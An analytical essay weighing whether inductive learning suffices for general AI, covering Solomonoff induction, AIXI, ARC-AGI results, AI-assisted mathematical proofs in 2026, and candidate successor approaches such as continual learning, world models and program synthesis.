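
To predict the next observation, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match the data so far. It then combines the predictions of the remaining programs, giving each its own weight.

The housemate has found Anna's plate on the table six mornings in a row. Suppose a 5-bit program produces "a plate every morning" and a 12-bit program produces "a plate every morning except each seventh". Both fit the six mornings, but the shorter one has 2^7, or 128, times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the chance of a plate on the seventh morning would be 128/129, about 99 per cent. If the table is bare that morning, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one remains. Nobody has to come up with the longer program at that point, because it was in the calculation from the beginning.

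Deutsch could object that "except each seventh" is a pattern and doesn't explain anything, but preferring short programs can also favour a hidden cause that appears nowhere in the data, as Neptune appeared nowhere in the table of Uranus's positions. Suppose the housemate also records that Anna's coat is missing and her room is dark on the same mornings. A program in which Anna is away one night a week, and everything else follows from that, would be shorter than one with three separate rules, and so would have more weight. The preference also gives less weight to grue, because a rule that mentions the 2030 date takes longer to write, as long as the programming language doesn't have that date built in.

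Solomonoff also proved that the method learns quickly. If a K-bit program generates the data, the squared errors of all the method's predictions add up to at most about 0.35 × K, however long the record becomes. For the 12-bit rule, this limit is about 4.

### AIXI and the choice of action

Solomonoff's method only predicts. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent, AIXI, which also acts and receives rewards. In AIXI, each program is a hypothesis about how the world responds to actions. AIXI considers each possible plan, calculates the total reward it would bring under each program that fits the past, and averages the results using Solomonoff's weights. It then takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and repeats the calculation.

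Imagine a machine with two buttons. The red one has always paid 1 coin, and nobody has pressed the blue one. Suppose the programs that fit give a 95 per cent chance that blue pays nothing and a 5 per cent chance that it pays 10 coins every time. With one press left, blue is worth 0.5 coins on average, so AIXI presses red. With ten presses left, pressing only red brings 10 coins. Trying blue once and then keeping to whichever button is better brings

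0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 100 = 13.55 coins

so AIXI tries blue. Hutter did not have to add curiosity separately. An agent of this kind experiments whenever the information is worth the cost, which is what Pearl's drug example calls for.

No computer can run either method exactly. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them, so nobody can complete the sum over programs. Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the calculation possible, but it would still take far too long. There are about 10^30 100-bit programs, each about as long as a dozen typed characters. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all.

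Putnam's argument shows that for every learner that can run on a computer, there is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the learner predicts every symbol wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of what the learner predicts, so a short addition to the learner's own program can generate the sequence. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because no computer can run it. If human brains are computable, there are sequences like this for people too.

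Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen programming language can also make AIXI so convinced that exploring is disastrous that it never tries. Solomonoff and Hutter answer the claim that induction can never, even in principle, reach a new hypothesis, but only results can show whether a neural network trained on a real budget will reach the right one in time.

### The ARC-AGI scores

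For five years, results on ARC supported Chollet's argument. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that the best score on the private puzzles had risen from 33 to 55.5 per cent that year, still well short of the 85 per cent target. One successful technique was to adjust a model's weights on each puzzle's examples before answering. A harder version followed in 2025. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's o3 solved 53 per cent of the original puzzles in one setting but only 3 per cent of the new ones, which the test's designers treat as noise. Its skill at the original puzzles had not carried over to similar new ones, as Chollet's argument predicts.

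That gap closed within about eighteen months. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in the latest competition passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The winner scored 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. All the winning systems can run offline.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. Players have to press the buttons to find out what each one does, work out the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

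| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher September score to the surrounding software, or harness. That is too strong, because neither setup gives the model the rules of any game, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. With the extra memory, GPT-6 Astra also needed less computing, which cost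 about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at its highest level of effort. However, the 30-point gap in November shows that the model was still poor at deciding what to write down.

These results refute the claim that systems built by inductive learning cannot pick up new skills in unfamiliar surroundings. They also show such a system learning from its own interventions, so Pearl's theorem doesn't apply to it as it would to a passive observer. GPT-6 Astra also appeared to form and test explanations. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But he usually proposes combining deep learning with something else, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company built in such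 an addition or the rule-writing emerged from training.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presented the number of actions a player needs as a measure of learning efficiency, which is narrower than Chollet's definition. On 96 per cent of levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. But the count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out everything the model learned in training, which included far more text than anyone could read and may have included many similar games. Chollet's formula would count that experience, so by his full definition the model could be better than people at playing new games and still be a much less efficient learner.

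### New mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accept it.

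The result bears on Larson's argument because experts had expected the problem to need new ideas. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that it would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that people had named this problem in advance, so the result avoids the common objection that AI solved a problem that happened to suit it.

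It is less clear how much of the invention was Claude's. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes choosing to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steering the work to the right analogous problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example is a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed that for a sum of length X over the primes and their powers, the chain should have length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone and sees no new technique in it so far. It is too early to be sure. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote a 265-page guide for human readers that still relies on thirteen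 steps it doesn't prove.

Other results involved less human help. In October OpenAI released several hundred proofs, and Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites a *Quanta* report that most came from a single prompt. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems even slightly better than existing methods do. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages published by Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes specialists had been using. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and that the two proofs establish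 different bounds.

An internal Claude model's work on the invariant subspace problem is an especially clear case of invention. An operator moves the points of a space around, and a subspace is invariant if the operator keeps all of its points inside it. For example, a globe's axis stays in place as the globe spins. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-behaved lengths and angles, has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones. The model built an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal proof, and three separate checkers accepted it. Mathematicians already had such operators for other kinds of space, but nobody had found one for a Hilbert space.

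If abduction means forming a hypothesis that nobody has proposed, as Peirce thought, these systems can do it in mathematics, so Larson's claim that no mixture of induction and deduction could do so is wrong, at least there. His argument that understanding everyday language requires abduction is no stronger, since chatbots now routinely explain why someone in a story acted as they did.

Deutsch's position is harder to refute, because he asks for good explanations as well as correct answers. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof has to give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. Their definition concerns the purpose of mathematics and has little bearing on what a machine can discover. People may also extract the explanation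 later, though Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that to take years.

Deutsch's point about choosing problems also holds, because people posed all of these questions. McCormick, whose talk Mitchell reported in spring 2026, thought that only humans could yet approach problems in entirely new ways. The new code makes that view hard to defend. But McCormick also argued that AI can do what Kuhn called normal science but not revolutionary science, and that claim is still open. In Kuhn's terms, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a solved puzzle, however hard, because it answers an old question within an accepted framework.

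### Is search with a checker a kind of induction?

A defender of Larson could say that the mathematical results did not come from induction. A model proposes steps, a checker uses deduction alone to reject the bad ones, and the search continues until a complete proof passes. A program could eventually find any proof that exists by trying every possible proof in alphabetical order, without learning from any examples.

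Such a program would also never finish in practice, for the same reason that nobody can run Solomonoff's method. The search succeeds because the model proposes promising steps, which it learned to do from human mathematics and from its own graded attempts. Training on those attempts is induction in the broad sense, and Song and colleagues show algebraically that for some methods it is the same calculation as fitting a model to examples. So the search for one particular proof is not induction, but the skill that makes it feasible comes from induction. The whole system combines the two forms of inference that Larson thought could not be enough.

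But the checker is essential to these results. Aaronson noted in November that none of the AI proofs with a Lean certificate had needed to be withdrawn, whereas several without one had. Marcus points out that Alpöge and Claude relied heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built for Lean, and that a field like medicine has no such resources. He compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. The comparison understates the breadth of the new systems, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while general-purpose models now write software, play unfamiliar games and prove theorems. In all of these tasks, though, a computer can check whether the result is right.

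### Tasks without a checker

AI is still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming. In METR's November tests, models failed to design a useful evaluation of AI and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Williams raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis does not carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

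One explanation for the gap is a lack of feedback. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. A proof checker can grade thousands of attempts in the time it takes to start one research programme, and that programme may take five years to judge, with the result still disputed. On this view, the gap comes from scarce experience, and better ways of grading open-ended work would narrow it without a new principle of learning. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports limits in the creativity and judgement of AI agents doing open-ended research, but thinks developers may overcome them soon.

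Human experts also get little feedback, though. A researcher may finish only a few dozen projects in a career, yet some become good judges of which ideas are promising. Some of that judgement comes from reading and from colleagues, which models can also learn from. If the rest comes from learning a lot from a few cases, Chollet's argument applies most strongly to these tasks. Developers can make up for inefficient learning with millions of graded attempts in mathematics and programming, but not in fields where each attempt takes years.

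## What might come after today's inductive learning?

Several research groups are building possible successors to today's methods, each meant to fix a particular fault, such as dependence on human data or the inability to keep learning after release. Nearly all of these systems would still generalise from experience, so they would extend inductive learning in the broad sense, even when their backers call them a new paradigm.

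### Learning from the system's own experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system trained on human data cannot get far beyond what people already know. They want AI to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. They date the start of the era of experience from AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems (Crouse, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us*, 2025). AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced about 100 million more by trial and error.

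The proposed agents would differ from current reasoning models in four ways. An agent would learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of from separate short conversations. It would act through sensors, machines and software as well as text. Its rewards would come from measured results, not from people's opinions of its answers. It could also reason in whatever way worked best, even if no human thinks that way.

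In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a user asks a health assistant for help getting fitter, and the assistant turns the request into a reward calculated from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's later feedback adjusts the formula. In *Experience Is More Than Reward*, Deniz objects that the proposal doesn't explain how the system would choose its measurements or what it would do when they conflict. If early runs improve the user's heart rate but reduce their sleep, somebody has to decide which matters more. Checking a proof involves no such choice, so AlphaProof's success is weak evidence that the method would work for health.

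Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London, which is trying to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached the top level of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. The approach has so far had its best results in games and proofs. Reasoning models already learn from graded attempts, so the proposal would greatly enlarge an existing training stage.

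Jerry Tworek, who worked at OpenAI and once thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, no longer believes it is enough. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that he compares learning football with learning mathematics. A footballer kicks the ball, sees where it goes and adjusts, much as in reinforcement learning. A mathematics student reads definitions, compares ideas and thinks them through, often without any outside reward. Tworek concludes that learning from experience needs several mechanisms, and that trial and error is only one of them.

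### Models that keep learning after release

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. The model can use what it learned in training and whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. It loses anything it learned from that text once the text is gone.

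Continual learning means that a deployed model keeps changing its weights. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what the network knew before. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that large language models still suffer from it. A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show the problem:

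output = a · x₁ + b · x₂

A model that computes ax + by, with a and b both equal to 1, correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). A new task requires it to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on that example alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, so the model now outputs 4 for the old input. Values of a = 3 and b = −1 would get both right. Training on the old and new examples together would find those values, but repeating everything a large model has learned would take a great deal of computation.

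Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, propose updating different parts of a network at different speeds. In their analysis, a transformer has only the two extremes, an attention mechanism that responds to every new word and layers of long-term knowledge that never change after training. Their design, Hope, adds speeds in between, so one block might update every few hundred words and another every few million. The fast blocks pick up new information and soon lose it, but the network can partly recover it from the slow blocks, which keep it longer. Hope also learns the rule it uses to update itself.

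The Google team reports promising results on learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and describes the systems as proofs of concept. The team calls Nested Learning a new learning paradigm, but judged by how much of the method changes, it is a new architecture, since every block still adjusts numbers to fit data.

Sutton has chosen another route, founding Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that Sutton had left Keen, programmer John Carmack's AI company. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton describes catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop. This method measures how useful each unit in a network is and keeps resetting a few of the least useful to random values.

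Sutton's group tested continual backprop on a long series of small tasks that each required a network to tell two kinds of image apart. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, because the network gradually lost its ability to learn. Continual backprop prevented this decline. The result is good evidence that a network can stay able to learn, but weaker evidence about forgetting, which is a separate problem. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model.

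Research from late 2026 has not settled where a model should put new knowledge. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a deployed model's updates never stop, so even slight damage from each one eventually erodes its general abilities. One way to limit the damage is LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A layer with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17 million weights, while a typical add-on for it has about 66,000 weights. Another option is a large memory table in which training changes only the rows the current task uses.

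Other researchers freeze all the weights and let the model keep notes. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows why rereading every note takes more computation as the notes accumulate. With a 200-word note on each of 1,000 solved problems, every new question would come with 200,000 words of notes. The paper's proposed system, GraphMemory, retrieves a limited number of related notes, so the amount of reading stays constant. Notes and weight changes may also work well together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use stored experience.

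In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had an open model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights without further training. They gave it access to those weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems, and tools for running itself. The model looked for differences between its internal activity in good and bad answers, wrote code to change the weights responsible, and tested the edited version on practice problems. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent.

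The result is narrower than the title suggests. Many of the original model's failures came from running out of space, in one case after it had repeated the same sentence 549 times. The researchers had asked for an edit that reduced such failures, so the model repaired a fault and did not learn new mathematics. It withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. Continual learning would require improvements to build on one another, but every session started from the original weights. Smaller models did much worse. One with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

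### Can a model pick up continual learning by imitation?

Language models learn a lot by copying people, but Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that they can't copy the way people learn. In his example, developers train a transformer to predict the moves of another program as that program teaches itself the video game Breakout over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue in the program's place. To keep improving as the program did, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of a million changes to another network's weights using only its own temporary calculations.

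Byrnes accepts that Solomonoff's method could do this with unlimited computing power, because its hypotheses include the learning program itself. A real transformer has far fewer hypotheses available. He argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm becomes after a million steps is to run it for a million steps.

In a second thought experiment, developers remove every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model has to work through that chain in a fixed number of layers, and start again for each word it writes. A student reading the same books would understand more every week because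 her brain changes as she reads.

One commenter replied that a model can write explanations for itself to use later, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write the kind that help it most. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material, which the model must again make sense of from scratch. Their main disagreement is whether any text could make a deep new concept usable within one pass through the layers. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment at the time.

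Later results weaken Byrnes's wider suggestion that language models are bad at inventing concepts missing from their training data. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a code unlike any specialists had been using, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. But an unfamiliar game has far fewer layers of new ideas than a new field of science, and the proof drew heavily on existing mathematics. Byrnes's narrower claim about imitation still stands, because reinforcement learning helped produce the models behind these results. Byrnes does not claim that language models cannot reach superintelligence.

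### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change. Yann LeCun defines it as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (AsiaOne, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, 2026). Supporters of world models think text is a poor source of this ability. A chatbot can describe how to pick up a coffee mug, but a robot also has to deal with the mug's shape, the movement of its own hand and the force of contact.

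LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each image x into a list of numbers, and a predictor P uses that list and an action a to predict the list for the next image. Training reduces the error:

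error = ‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The model doesn't have to predict the image itself. Video from a moving car may show thousands of leaves fluttering in the wind. Nobody can predict exactly how they will move, and a driver doesn't need to. A JEPA can omit the leaves from its lists and keep the positions of other cars.

With this freedom, an encoder can reduce the error to zero by giving every image the same list, and learn nothing. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) prevents this by requiring the lists to spread out in a bell-curve pattern in every direction. LeWAM also learns to propose actions while learning to predict their effects. It plans by sampling several actions, predicting where each would lead and picking the best. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent on longer tasks.

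Spoken or written instructions create a further problem for robots. If a robot picks up a red cup, the result should be the same whether its instructions mentioned a red cup or a blue one, but mixing language into the model can change the prediction. JEPA Dots, which researchers from a Chinese company, Tsinghua University and Stanford released in December 2026, keeps the instructions separate from the information about what an action does. 智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84.9 per cent of attempts at 40 tasks it had trained on, with only 39.1 million parameters. Two other small models had scored 78.7 and 82.8 per cent. But OpenVLA-OFT, a model built on a language model and nearly 200 times as large, had already averaged 97.1 per cent on this benchmark in 2025. Researchers have shown that the JEPA approach can be efficient, but not yet that it can do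 things its rivals can't.

AMI Labs has plenty of money to keep trying, with $1.03 billion in funding according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article reports that research from LeCun's circle in May 2026 found current JEPA models to be brittle. In September, an AMI Labs vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

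Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, is taking a very different approach at World Labs. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates images, which JEPA avoids doing. Each picture in its context has a position in three-dimensional space, and Atlas predicts what a camera would see from another position. It can usually reconstruct a real place from two or three photographs, generating whatever they don't show, and can produce a minute of high-resolution video. Atlas is a kind of transformer, and World Labs expects it to keep improving with more computing power. It therefore applies the existing method to new data, whereas JEPA changes what the network predicts. Both are still inductive because they learn patterns from examples.

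### Program synthesis and neuro-symbolic systems

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus described a simple failure of the neural networks of the time. He trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it still put a 0 at the end. A person would have guessed the rule "output = input", which works for any number. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules of this kind, an approach called neuro-symbolic AI.

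Program synthesis produces such rules automatically. Given some examples, the system searches for a short program that turns each input into the right output, then runs the program on new inputs. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 20 basic operations, there are 3.2 million programs of five steps and about 10 trillion of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow the choice to three likely operations at each step, only about 59,000 ten-step programs would be left to try. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea in 2025 to develop program synthesis guided by deep learning.

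*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) tests how far program search can go without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, looks for programs that describe the examples as briefly as possible. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 each. The neural program that won the 2025 contest had scored 24.03 per cent; combined with AlexNot, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. A version of AlexNot for scientific data rediscovered known equations in physics and biology from a few noisy measurements.

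This supports the claim that symbolic methods can improve neural networks using few resources. But the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25 per cent without explicit program search, so other approaches can also do well on these puzzles, and one has so far done better.

Language models have made the combination much more powerful outside puzzles. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than required by the method known since 1969. The approach depends on an automatic test, as with the proofs discussed earlier.

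Finding a program that fits examples is a form of induction, and preferring short programs makes it a practical relative of Solomonoff's method. Only the older kind of symbolic AI, in which people write the rules, avoids induction. A pure program-synthesis system would still be a bigger change than a new architecture, since it would learn by searching for programs instead of adjusting weights. Case and Danger favour hybrids instead.

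### Learning algorithms modelled on the brain

People can become experts from far fewer examples than a language model needs, and they go on learning for decades. Some researchers therefore hope to find out how the brain learns and build a machine that learns the same way. Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies brain algorithms at the research organisation Astera, thinks the brain uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns to predict what will happen and uses the predictions to choose what to do.

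In his account, most of the brain, including the cortex, starts life with very little knowledge and learns from experience. It builds a model of the world, proposes thoughts and plans, and estimates how good each would be. Older parts, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply inborn rewards and punishments, including hunger, pain and some social feelings. These signals correct the estimates, and the changes are permanent, so later learning can build on them.

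If Byrnes is right, the best evidence that such an algorithm works is human history, in which people invented language, mathematics and science without a more advanced species to copy. His nearest machine examples are programs like AlphaZero, which started from random play and reached expert level at chess and Go. But AlphaZero had exact rules and could play millions of games, while people learn in a messy world from a few attempts. Nobody has described the brain's algorithm in enough detail to build it, and Tworek suspects that several algorithms work together.

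Other groups borrow single features of the brain. Brainwaves partly inspired the different update speeds in Nested Learning. Oak Lab wants a trillion-parameter system that learns continuously on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. One Nvidia H100 chip can draw about 35 times as much. All these systems would learn from experience, so they would still be inductive in the broad sense. Whether they would need a new principle of learning depends on what the brain's algorithm turns out to be.

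### An architecture still to be found

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks there is another major architecture to be found. In a 2026 talk quoted in Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he did not claim to have found it, but he bet that it would be as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs, the networks they replaced.

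Marcus treats this as an admission that AI needs a breakthrough. Altman's quoted statement is weaker than that, because a better architecture can exist even if the present one is good enough to keep improving. He was also talking about a new architecture, which could still use the same principle of learning. Early tests might miss such an architecture if, as with the transformer, its advantage became large only at scale.

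Tworek and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, founded Core Automation to look for such an architecture. They want it to keep learning after release and to perform more steps of computation. A transformer usually has between a few dozen and about a hundred layers, so information passes through a fixed number of steps before each word comes out. Written reasoning, which Anil regards as a patch, gets around this limit by feeding every word back into the network, but it is slow and takes a lot of computation because the model has to produce the words one at a time. According to 机器之心, the founders don't think they must abandon the transformer entirely, and they have publicly described a set of requirements but no working design.

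### The case for no successor

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano introduced the idea of "prosaic" AI, meaning human-level AI built without any fundamentally new insight into how intelligence works. He thought it plausible that large neural networks with simple additions such as memory, trained by some form of reinforcement learning, would be enough. He argued that safety researchers should prepare for this possibility because they could already study the methods involved.

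The description fits today's reasoning models well, including those behind the recent mathematical proofs. Many of them also keep notes or use outside tools, much like the additions Christiano had in mind.

Supporters of the prosaic view also think models may not need continual weight updates. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang* points out that a context window of 128,000 word fragments holds about as much as a 300-page book, which leaves plenty of room for learning from examples in the prompt. According to Byrnes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that longer context windows might be enough. If so, a model could learn a job by reading the job's records, much as a new employee does, and the developer could add the most useful lessons to the next training run.

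A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that current methods might automate AI research even if they could never invent something as deep as linear algebra on their own. In the commenter's view, existing models already have the relevant knowledge of mathematics, statistics and programming, and many possible improvements need only small extensions of it. The automated researchers could then look for the missing method, so the lack of a successor today would not be a permanent limit.

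In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, rejected the common explanation that AI's economic value is limited because businesses are slow to adopt new technology. He argued that companies hire skilled people quickly, so models that could really do the same work would already be producing far more value outside programming. The advances of 2026 came later, but they were greatest where a computer can check the answer, so they are weak evidence that present methods can learn an ordinary job from a few months of experience.

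"No successor" can also describe very different futures. Christiano's definition of prosaic AI rules out only a fundamentally new insight, so it allows new training stages and probably new architectures. Nested Learning, a successful JEPA or the architecture Altman expects could all be part of prosaic AI. That idea conflicts most with the view of people such as Deutsch, who think a principle of learning is missing.

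### Results that would show a new curve had begun

The last column of the table gives results that would be hard to explain as continued progress from existing methods. A higher score on a familiar benchmark would not be enough to show a paradigm shift, because those methods keep raising such scores too.

| Candidate | Size of change | Still inductive in the broad sense? | Result that would show a new curve had begun |
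|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the system's own experience | Training stage | Yes | An agent improves for months at a task with no automatic checker and overtakes models trained mainly on human data |
| Continual learning | Architecture, or a training stage if small add-ons are enough | Yes | A deployed model gains new skills through thousands of updates, keeps its old ones, and beats a frozen copy that has the same notes |
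| World models | Architecture for JEPA; mainly new data for Atlas | Yes | Robots succeed at most household tasks in homes they have never seen, with less training data than rival systems |
| Program synthesis and neuro-symbolic systems | Architecture for hybrids; closer to a new principle if program search replaces the adjustment of weights | Yes, unless people write the rules | A system matches the best neural models on varied practical tasks after seeing a small fraction of their data |
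| Brain-like learning | Unknown; possibly a new principle | Yes, on Byrnes's account | A system becomes expert in a new field from about as much experience as a person needs |
| Altman's undiscovered architecture | Architecture | Probably | A network matches transformers with much less computing power, and its advantage grows with size |
| No successor (prosaic AI) | None, or further training stages | Yes | No new curve: current methods keep improving, including at open-ended work and at learning a job from its records |

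## If a new paradigm is needed, how soon would it come and how much delay would it cause?

In two essays in May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that even if language models can never become generally intelligent, their successor could arrive within a few years and cause little delay. He was disagreeing with people who think AI needs a new paradigm, who often conclude that human-level AI must be far off. The delay may be shorter than the wait for a new method, because existing methods may keep improving during the wait.

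### Lindy's Law and Gott's argument

To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an exact version in *Nature* in 1993. If there is nothing special about the present moment, an observer is equally likely to have arrived at any point in a thing's life. There is an even chance that this point falls in the first half, in which case the thing has at least as long left as it has already lasted. More generally, something that has lasted T years lasts at least t more with probability

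T / (T + t)

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His formula gave an even chance that the wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. One success is weak evidence for the formula, since such a forecast should be right half the time.

Alexander's example is a pair of geysers, each with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If one last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86 per cent chance that it will erupt within the next hour. If the other last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 880 million.

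Alexander dates AI's rapid improvement through scaling from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent. The transformer was nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25 per cent. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years.

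The formula also gives a one in four chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. "As long again" is the median of Gott's distribution, whose average is infinite, although Alexander describes Lindy's Law as a statement about averages.

The rule works only when we know nothing else about how long something will last. An 80-year-old doesn't have an even chance of reaching 160, because we know how long people live. Alexander accepts this and would prefer a model of data centres and algorithms to a rule of thumb. The present may also not be a random moment in the trend, since people tend to ask when a trend will end once they suspect it is ending.

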